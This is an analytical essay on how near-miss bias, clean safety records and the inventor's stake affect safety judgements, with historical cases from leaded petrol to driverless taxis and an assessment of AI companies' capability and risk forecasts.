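A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower only after a failure.

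This resembles *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge the same decision more favourably when it turns out well. The classic 1988 experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same bias when 692 people rated medical decisions.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, every participant read the same data about past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information made riskier choices. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. That weakens the charitable explanation that they had learned the danger was smaller. It also suggests a problem with judging AI leaders by the probabilities they state. After a few lucky escapes, a chief executive could give the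 same probability of catastrophe as before and still become more willing to release a risky model.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from taking fewer precautions after a lucky escape. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* covers a study by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) in which members of the public and professional risk experts decided how much flood insurance to buy and whether to flee a hurricane. In both groups, people who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance protected themselves less, and some bought no insurance.

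These choices were hypothetical, and real behaviour can differ. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people there had evacuated. In *Close encounters*, Dillon cites research which found that these needless evacuations had only a minor effect on whether people left when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year.

A near miss can even make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. NASA took the first view when it cited a "safety factor of three". Reporting that gas had burned a third of the way through a seal that should not burn at all would have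 encouraged the second.

### Ten AI releases without a catastrophe

If a company has released ten models and none has caused a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk per release is about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The record counts against extreme pessimism about those models, because if each release had carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of ten safe releases in a row would have been about one in a thousand. But the company would need 299 safe releases to bring the limit down to 1 per cent.

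Even the 26 per cent figure assumes that the releases were alike, but each model is usually more capable than the last. If the first ten were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the record would be clean however careless the company was. The risk could also rise with each release. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles each time, the company has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten releases safely, but the eleventh carries a risk of about 10 per cent.

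If a company counts each use of a model as a trial, a single release gives it millions or billions of trials, but this lowers the risk per trial without making the next year look any safer. After a billion uses without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk is 3 in a billion per use, so the next billion uses could still bring about three catastrophes. The uses also aren't independent, because once one person finds a way around a safeguard, thousands of others can copy it.

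The company may also restart the count after it fixes a problem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on how much more testing safety-critical software needs after a fix. They found that it is more cautious to keep counting the old failure and assume the fix made no difference than to start again from zero. That is sensible for AI too, since a fix can miss the real cause. A company that has patched the same kind of fault three times shouldn't claim a clean record since the last patch.

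*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies already work under the conditions that led to the Challenger disaster, including pressure to ship, false assurance from past success and weak independent oversight. It adds that warning signs are harder to read in AI than in older technologies. NASA's engineers could measure how much of a seal had burned away, but nobody can measure how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. The comparison with NASA can't show how likely a disaster is, since an organisation can work under these conditions for years without one. Tinsley has written that near misses come before many, if not most, man-made disasters, but that doesn't show how many near misses aren't followed by a disaster.

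### What frequent small harms can show

The best reply on the companies' behalf is that they can point to counts of small harms, not just the absence of catastrophes. AI models often cause such harms, for example by giving dangerous advice or helping with a minor fraud. Feynman made a similar point about rockets. If the risk of disaster is fairly high, a reasonable number of flights will produce enough troubles and near failures to estimate it with ordinary statistics. The Shuttle's engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

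The same method works for AI. Suppose a company checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds dangerous advice in 40. The estimated rate is 0.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.52 per cent, which is far more informative than "below 26 per cent".

A record like this strongly supports measurements of a current model. It can also support the claim that a safeguard works against ordinary users, though less so against determined attackers. If the company has promised to report and fix such harms, outsiders can see whether it keeps that promise.

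A record without a disaster is much weaker evidence about catastrophe than about smaller harms. One way to estimate the risk of catastrophe is to multiply how often a small failure happens by the chance that it turns into a large one. For example, testers might find that one attempt in 1,000 to get help with a biological weapon succeeds. The company would still need to know how likely a person who got that help would be to build and use the weapon. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in a million, their final estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, however carefully the testers measured the first number. Small harms could also become rarer while the risk of catastrophe grows, because a more capable model may make fewer everyday mistakes but be more useful to a terrorist.

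The count also has to be complete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that when assessors are unsure which kinds of failure occurred, they should consider every possibility and use the one that gives them least confidence. An AI company can't see what users do with an answer after they close the window, so its count of harms is probably too low.

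People may not act on small harms even when they notice them. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 841 people faced simulated disasters. Participants moved away from danger more readily after a single large disaster than after repeated small ones, although the overall risk was the same.

A clean record is stronger evidence if someone has tried hard to find failures. Feynman admired the independent group that checked the Shuttle's flight software. It tested each version as a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Unexpected errors had turned up only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests as unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. A new AI model usually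 differs from the last one by much more than that, so past success is an even weaker reason to test it less.

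## How have inventors and founders done when they judged the safety of their own technology?

NASA's managers misjudged a spacecraft that other people had designed. Inventors and founders know their own technology far better, but they also have more to lose if the public decides it is dangerous. We chose the six cases below, which range from leaded petrol to driverless taxis, because we know how they turned out. They can therefore show how an inventor's judgement goes right or wrong, but not how often each happens.

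Inventors who were right about safety are easy to forget. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a lift platform high above a crowd in New York and had the rope cut. His safety brake held, and lifts became a very safe way to travel. Otis had a product to sell, as did the inventor of leaded petrol 70 years later.

### Thomas Midgley and leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley ran fuel research at General Motors (GM). In December 1921 his laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped "knocking", a fault in how fuel burns that limited engine power. A year later the American Chemical Society's New York section gave him a prestigious medal.

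People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes warnings that scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere sent to Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering. One chemist who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might endanger the public, Midgley replied that the problem had received very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". The fuel went on sale in February 1923, and that year Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million annually.

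In October 1924 workers who made the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse, and five of them soon died. Midgley met reporters at the company's headquarters, where he poured the additive over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute, and blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions. According to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, he had recently spent several months in Florida recovering from lead poisoning.

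Even without that detail, Midgley's demonstration would have shown only that a grown man could stand a minute's exposure. The public needed to know what would happen to millions of people, including children, who breathed small amounts for years. Otis, by contrast, had staged the accident that frightened people. Midgley also pointed out that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted fuel for over a year without any reported illness, but nobody had been looking for slow poisoning.

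Some of his critics misjudged the danger too. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could give passers-by gas poisoning and mania. The real harm was much less dramatic and therefore easier to deny.

The official check on Midgley's claim was weak. The US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded petrol, under a contract that let GM control the results and the date of their release. The day after Midgley's press conference, the Bureau reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Scientists including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

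In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington. According to the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told delegates that no federal law allowed his service to control interstate shipments of the additive, even if it proved harmful. The delegate list gives Robert Kehoe's affiliation as the Cincinnati College of Medicine, but he also worked for the companies. Kehoe argued against discarding such a useful material because of opinions, and said the industry would give it up if someone demonstrated an actual hazard.

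This principle, which historians have named after Kehoe, let the companies sell the fuel until critics could prove harm, while the companies held most of the money and data needed to prove it. In 1926 the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public. According to two historians quoted by the BBC, laboratories and scientists funded by GM and its partner company, Ethyl, conducted all studies of tetraethyl lead for the next four decades. Kehoe led much of this work.

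In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. By about 1990 the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three-quarters, though manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in most food cans.

Midgley also told chemists in April 1925 that, so far as science knew, tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. His own laboratory had found other additives, and racing engines already ran on blends containing ethyl alcohol, which was harder to patent and control because any farmer could distil it from grain. Ignorance can't explain Midgley's statement, since fuel additives were the subject he knew best. It is therefore more revealing about skill than his claims about health, which was outside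 his expertise.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed it, the bomb yielded 15 megatons and spread fallout over 7,000 square miles. People usually blame the islanders' exposure to radiation on the physicists' mistaken prediction of the yield.

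Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, show that misjudging the yield and misjudging the fallout were separate mistakes. The Castle Bravo bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers underestimated how much energy one of them would add. But they knew their estimate was uncertain, and eleven days before the test they gave the organisers an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which they didn't expect the bomb to reach but thought safety planning should allow for. The organisers used the highest possible yield to plan the protection of people and the most probable yield to plan the protection of equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay. The actual yield was more than twice the best estimate, but the safety margin covered the error.

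The fallout forecast fared worse. It relied heavily on a 1952 test called Mike, which yielded 10.4 megatons. Scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of Mike's debris, and many inferred that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would disperse and lose much of its radioactivity before coming down. For Bravo, planners modelled the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They added safety margins, such as assuming that significant fallout would last 12 hours instead of 6, but did not change the dimensions of the column.

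Bravo's cloud was 75 miles wide within ten minutes, and heavy particles of coral soon dropped out of its top. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching uninhabited islands 110 miles away. The fallout overexposed about 665 residents of nearby atolls. Eight months before Bravo, Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, had reported possible fallout from the upper part of that cloud. Planners treated this as academic because they expected any such particles to take more than 12 hours to land and to be only weakly radioactive by then.

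Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at its predicted yield. As evidence, they cite a 7-megaton test in the same series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing.

The weather was a third issue. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had not followed the forecast. But the commanders of the test wrote that the forecast had been essentially correct, with an error of about 10 degrees at the important heights, and their weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad. At a midnight briefing before the test, a pessimistic forecast had shown winds at fairly low altitudes blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll. The commanders went ahead because they thought these winds were too slow to carry fallout that far. Kunkle and Ristvet defend that reasoning, since the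 fallout that reached Rongelap came from much higher up. They worked for Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency, so they had a stake in the matter, but photographs of the cloud and measurements at sea after a later test support their account.

The planners were also under pressure. Some in Washington believed the future of the free world might depend on the test. Before Mike, the military had moved the population of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. By the time of Bravo's series, budgets were tighter and Mike had seemed harmless, so officials wanted to avoid evacuations if at all possible. Because of secrecy, few people outside the programme could question the forecast.

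### Edward Teller on reactors and fallout

The physicist Edward Teller, who later helped invent the hydrogen bomb, chaired a committee that the Atomic Energy Commission formed in 1947 to judge the safety of proposed reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* quotes his recollection that the committee was "about as popular—and also necessary—as a traffic cop".

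Engineers often learn by trial and error, but an error with a reactor could be catastrophic, so Teller said "the trials had to be on paper". The committee made each designer describe the worst plausible accident and show that the reactor could prevent it or limit the damage. When a college in North Carolina proposed the first civilian reactor, on a busy campus, the committee asked about runaway reactions, fire, sabotage, earthquakes and routine leaks. The Commission refused to deliver the fuel until the college resolved every safety question.

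McCullough, Mills and Teller explained this caution in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*. Reactors had had essentially no serious accidents, but they called them "deceptively safe" and attributed the absence of deaths from a runaway reactor to luck. They wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day. They thought operators had a moral obligation to protect a reactor's neighbours, who, unlike its workers, had not knowingly accepted its dangers. They added that scientists still had much to learn about how radiation affects living things. In 1961 a runaway at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed three operators, which suggests that McCullough, Mills and Teller were right not to trust the clean record.

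Teller sounded very different when he discussed fallout from weapons tests. In 1958 he became director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which he had helped to found, and campaigned against a ban on testing. *Our Nuclear Future*, which he wrote that year with the physicist Albert Latter, compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. In a televised debate with Linus Pauling, the chemist who later made mistaken claims about vitamin C, Teller said that no decent statistics had proved such small doses harmful, and he thought they might even be helpful.

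The comparison with cigarettes may have been reasonable for the average person, but it left out the total harm. If fallout gave each of three billion people a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, 30,000 people would die, even though nobody would notice their own risk. Individual risks also varied widely, partly because children who drank fresh milk received much higher doses of radioactive iodine than most adults. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests alone would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer among Americans, though the true figure could be from about 11,000 to 212,000. Most people survive thyroid cancer, but this is still a lot of harm.

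### The Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford, who led some of the first work, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks.

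About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had hardly any data on the danger. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to how risky each experiment seemed. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous ones. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

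The inventors of recombinant DNA seem to have overestimated its danger. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the research. The precautions might explain that, but scientists also tested the risk directly. In the late 1970s NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH had already begun to relax its rules by then. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but was already arguing at Asilomar for lifting the restrictions.

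The pause held up these scientists' own careers, which made their warning more credible. Few of them had money in the technology yet, since Genentech, the first big company to use it, was founded only in 1976. But they also had selfish reasons for caution. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and writing their own rules might keep politicians from writing stricter ones.

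The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. This made agreement easier and kept the scientists close to the laboratory work they knew. It also meant that a group of mostly biologists decided which dangers deserved discussion.

### Stockton Rush and the Titan

Stockton Rush trained as an aerospace engineer and co-founded OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its submersible, the Titan, had a hull made largely of carbon fibre, while other deep-diving submersibles use steel or titanium. The Titan reached the wreck in 2021 and 2022. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way down, killing Rush and four others.

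David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had objected more than five years earlier. In January 2018 he wrote a report on the first version of the Titan that criticised imperfections in its hull, among other things. The BBC's *Boss of Titan sub firm said: 'No-one is dying under my watch'* describes the transcript of a heated meeting that year in which Rush told Lochridge that he had no desire to die and that the Titan was "one of the safest things I will ever do".

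OceanGate dismissed Lochridge that month. In an email that the U.S. Coast Guard has published, he told the federal workplace safety agency that the viewport's manufacturer had certified it to only 1,000 metres, while OceanGate meant to take passengers to 4,000. According to GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing*, his complaint led to a legal dispute, and he testified that OceanGate's lawyers had threatened him and his wife. He eventually dropped the complaint.

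A safety warning can be worth acting on even if the critic is wrong about which part will fail. Lochridge was right that OceanGate had not shown the vessel to be safe, but he didn't predict exactly how it would fail. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concluded that the viewport had probably held and that the carbon-fibre cylinder was the most likely point of failure. Lochridge had criticised an earlier cylinder, which OceanGate replaced after finding damage in it in 2019.

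Before building the replacement hull, OceanGate tested two one-third-scale models, which failed at pressures equivalent to depths of 3,000 and 3,300 metres. The wreck lies at 3,800 metres. The company decided that the small models had worse flaws than a full-sized hull would have. It changed its manufacturing method and built the full hull without testing any models made the new way. It then tested that hull four times, at pressures equivalent to depths of 3,875 to 4,250 metres, and the hull survived. The Safety Board wrote that normal practice would be hundreds or possibly thousands of test cycles, to find out how long the hull would last under repeated use.

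The Board thinks each dive probably damaged the hull a little more. If so, each dive made the next one more dangerous, while each safe return made Rush's confidence seem more justified. On 15 July 2022, people inside the Titan heard a loud bang as it came up. Four days later, a strain gauge gave abnormal readings that may have indicated damage. OceanGate continued the dives without thoroughly inspecting the hull.

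OceanGate relied on microphones to warn of an imminent failure, but it had never shown that the warning would come early enough to surface and get everybody out, which could take three and a half hours. According to the Jerusalem Post, the Coast Guard found that Rush had set all the alarm thresholds himself and had opposed fitting an audible alarm.

No outside body had approved the Titan's design. In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate argued that agencies that certify vessels can take years to approve a new idea, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before real-world tests would hold back rapid progress. OceanGate was partly right, since nobody had written standards for a hull like the Titan's. But that same year, one such agency certified another company's titanium submersible for repeated dives to the deepest parts of the ocean, so ambitious designs could be certified. Canadian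 officials knew about OceanGate's expeditions, and a government observer who joined one in 2021 reported that no regulator had approved the Titan, but Canada's transport department never inspected it.

Experts inside OceanGate who raised concerns met resistance, and some left. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that by 2023 the company lacked people with expertise in engineering and marine operations, and may no longer have had anyone who understood how dangerous that was. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) called the deaths preventable and blamed a toxic workplace culture and ineffective whistleblower protections, as well as the engineering.

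Rush had a financial interest in the Titan, but he also risked his life in it, so it is hard to believe he was lying about the main danger. An inventor's willingness to share a risk is better evidence of what the inventor believes than of the risk's actual size, though people often take it as evidence that the risk is small. An AI executive who fears for their own children has shown sincerity in the same way, but outsiders still need to ask what the executive's estimate is based on.

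### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023, and both said their cars crashed less often than human drivers. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had co-founded the company and sold it to GM. Waymo had grown out of a project that Google started in 2009. Both companies had solved engineering problems that many competitors had failed to solve, and both needed the public and regulators to let them expand.

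In April 2023 Cruise announced in a blog post that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions. The university study behind the human comparison came out months later. That summer Cruise bought newspaper advertisements saying that humans are terrible drivers.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise told regulators about the collision but did not clearly tell them about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Vogt resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

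Cruise's figure of 54 per cent may well have been accurate, but a collision rate doesn't measure what a car does when someone is trapped underneath it. Cruise broke a separate promise, implied by its dealings with regulators, to report what its cars did.

Waymo's researchers published their methods in a scientific journal. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 85 per cent fewer than the 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo later put crash data online for others to analyse. Waymo employees did much of the research, and the result depends on how they chose the human comparison, but a critic could see that choice and try another.

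Even good published evidence has limits. A later Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles, which is enough to measure injury rates but too few to measure death rates. By the rule of three described earlier, a car that drove that far without causing a death could still cause up to about 5 deaths per 100 million miles, while the rate on American roads is about 1.3. Averages can also hide specific faults. In late 2025, school officials in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after a software update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall.

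### Does skill explain who judged well?

Differences in technical skill explain little about how well these people judged safety, because nearly all of them were highly skilled. Rush was probably the weakest engineer relative to his task, but Midgley, one of the strongest, made a false claim about his own speciality. Skill did matter at Los Alamos, where the designers set a sound upper limit for their bomb but planners misjudged how its debris would behave in the stratosphere. This fits the research on transfer, since nobody had much experience with clouds that size.

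Whether someone had something to lose fits the outcomes somewhat better. Midgley, Rush and Vogt all stood to lose by admitting doubt, but so did Waymo and Otis. A financial stake is a reason to discount someone's reassurance, but not to assume that their technology is unsafe.

Teller's case is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because he had the same knowledge of physics in both roles. On the committee, his job was to find faults and he had no reactor of his own to defend. As head of a weapons laboratory, he needed the tests to continue. He treated uncertainty about how radiation affects people as a reason to be careful with reactors, but he treated the lack of proof that fallout caused cancer as a reason to continue testing, much as Kehoe had argued about lead.

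Other things changed besides his role, though. Teller feared the Soviet Union and might have accepted more risk for weapons than for electricity, whatever his job. He may also have been further outside his expertise when he spoke about fallout, since the effect of low doses of radiation is more a question for biologists than physicists. But the paper on reactors acknowledged the same gap in biological knowledge, which suggests that he could recognise it when his job gave him a reason to.

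Outside checks seem to have worked mainly by giving someone the power to say no. The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold fuel from a college, and California could take Cruise's cars off the road. The Surgeon General had no such power over leaded petrol, and nobody used such power over the Titan submersible. Asilomar doesn't fit this pattern, because the scientists wrote the first rules for themselves and still erred on the side of caution.

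Hindsight makes these cases look clearer than they were, because it is easy to call the checks on a submersible weak after it has imploded. A fairer study would list every new product in an industry over some period, ask people who don't know the outcomes to rate each inventor's skill, stake and outside checks, and then test which ratings predicted harm. Based on these few cases, I tentatively conclude that role, stake and outside checks explain the outcomes better than skill does.

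| Judgement | Capability record | Stake | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midgley: leaded petrol is safe | Discovered the additive | Large profits for GM | GM controlled the main early study | Decades of lead exposure |
| Bravo designers: at most about 15 megatons | Had built Mike | Success of the weapons programme | Little, because of secrecy | Limit held; best estimate far too low |
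| Bravo planners: fallout will miss the islands | Had run earlier tests | Speed and cost | Little, because of secrecy | About 665 islanders overexposed |
| Teller: assume reactors are dangerous | Leading physicist | No reactor of his own to defend | His committee was the check | Later accidents supported caution |
| Teller: fallout is a trivial risk | Co-invented the hydrogen bomb | His laboratory needed tests | Public critics such as Pauling | Small average risk, large total harm |
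| Asilomar: pause, then proceed carefully | Invented the methods | Delay to their own research | NIH rules from 1976 | No known epidemic; danger probably overestimated |
| Rush: the Titan is very safe | Had reached the Titanic | His company and his life | None that could stop him | Five deaths |
| Cruise: safer than human drivers | Ran driverless taxis | Expansion and investment | State and federal regulators | Lost its permits after hiding a fault |
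| Waymo: safer than human drivers | Ran driverless taxis | Expansion and investment | Regulators, journals and public data | Fewer injury crashes; some faults remained |

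## How have AI companies' safety judgements held up?

AI companies have been making public judgements about safety for less than a decade. As with the inventors, we can't tell from the best-known cases how often the companies have been wrong. Forecasts of capability are a useful comparison because skill at building AI should help most with those.

### Forecasts of capability

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI research division, in 2010. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. He still thought 2025 the most likely year, gave 2028 as his average, and was 90 per cent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. A commenter objected that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed, and named an MIT scientist who did. Legg replied that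 he hoped the scientist was right.

No company produced a system in 2025 that most people would call human-level, and Legg still treated human-level AI as a future event in November 2026. But his range runs until 2036, and a forecast of 2025 already looks much better than one of 2070 would.

Some of his smaller predictions are easier to score. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. The 2020 record was a little under half that, and a machine passed the mark in 2022. He was less accurate about how AI would advance. He thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that neuroscience would provide useful hints about the right algorithms. Much of the progress since has come from training fairly simple algorithms with far more computing power and data.

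Dario Amodei and his colleagues forecast early that trends in AI models would continue when models cost billions of dollars to train, and so far they have. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from 10 March 2025, he recalled that around 2019 they were measuring these trends in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000.

In the same interview he made a much more precise forecast. He thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant. The most charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's, since its staff were likely to adopt the tools early.

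Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, checked the forecast after seven months in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and estimated that AI was writing closer to 50 per cent of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's own figures came later. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) covers a company report on May 2026, and Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) covers the document Anthropic filed with regulators before selling shares to the public.

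| Date | What the figure covers | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Code added to Anthropic's main codebase | Single digits |
| October 2025 | The same, by Redwood Research's estimate | About 50% |
| May 2026 | The same | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | "Contributions" to Anthropic's code | Over 90% |

Amodei was right about the direction, but Anthropic seems to have taken 15 to 18 months to reach 90 per cent, rather than the three to six he predicted. Redwood Research interpreted his words as about a 65 per cent chance of getting there within six months. On that reading, his squared error is 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50 per cent. Redwood, which had seven more months of evidence, estimated 9 to 15 months.

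The September figure has weaknesses too. Montoro points out that Anthropic doesn't say whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and doesn't say how much of the code went into use without human corrections. Anthropic warns in the filing that outsiders haven't verified several of its operating figures. Still, a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a filing, so the figure deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

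Amodei's later comments on the missed forecast bothered Redwood more than the forecast itself. In October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer pressed him, he said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first statement. Redwood concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand remarks, especially when he has a reason to make progress sound fast, but could believe precise claims in Anthropic's system cards. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That may be fair for the long-run trend, but a margin of a year or two is very large for a forecast about the next six months.

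### OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI made its first famous safety judgement in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. It explained the decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), saying people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI also said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The announcement doesn't use the phrase "too dangerous to release", though newspapers often reported that OpenAI had described GPT-2 that way. Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later co-founded Anthropic, were among the announcement's authors.

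OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But the last delay held back very little, because the next largest version was already public and its text was almost as credible. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version's.

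Critics had doubted the danger from the start. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without providing evidence. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

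It is usually impossible to learn what would have happened if a company had been less cautious, but GPT-2 came close to a natural experiment. In August 2019, two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. No wave of abuse followed, which is good evidence that OpenAI was too cautious about this model, though the same caution might have been justified for later ones. OpenAI also predicted that such concerns would grow as models improved, and that prediction has held up well.

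OpenAI kept the small promises it made along the way, though they were easy to keep. It had said it would discuss the policy publicly again after six months, and it did. In August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless partners or misuse gave it a reason not to, and it released the model in November.

### Warnings that held up better

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview looked similar, but Anthropic gave much better evidence for it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, the model wrote 181 working attacks, while the previous model had managed two in several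 hundred attempts. Anthropic gave the model to companies that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

People outside Anthropic had noticed the same trend. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that AI-written reports of security flaws had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings. He was describing AI tools in general, so his comment supports Anthropic's warning but doesn't confirm its figures for Mythos. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement about it, but he thought the caution was warranted this time. Later in 2026 Anthropic put a model of this kind on general sale with extra safeguards, much as it had said it would.

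Amodei's warnings about biological weapons have also held up fairly well. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might be able to help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. In the March 2025 interview he said Anthropic's models might reach a dangerous level that year, meaning that an unskilled person could follow a model's instructions and do something that would otherwise take a PhD in virology. That May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI took a similar precaution with one of its products in July.

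These warnings were about what models could do, so they are partly capability forecasts. Nobody has publicly linked a large biological attack to AI. The safeguards may have helped, or very few people may both want to carry out such an attack and be able to do the laboratory work. Amodei's record of forecasting capabilities is therefore better evidence that models will have dangerous knowledge than that a catastrophe will follow.

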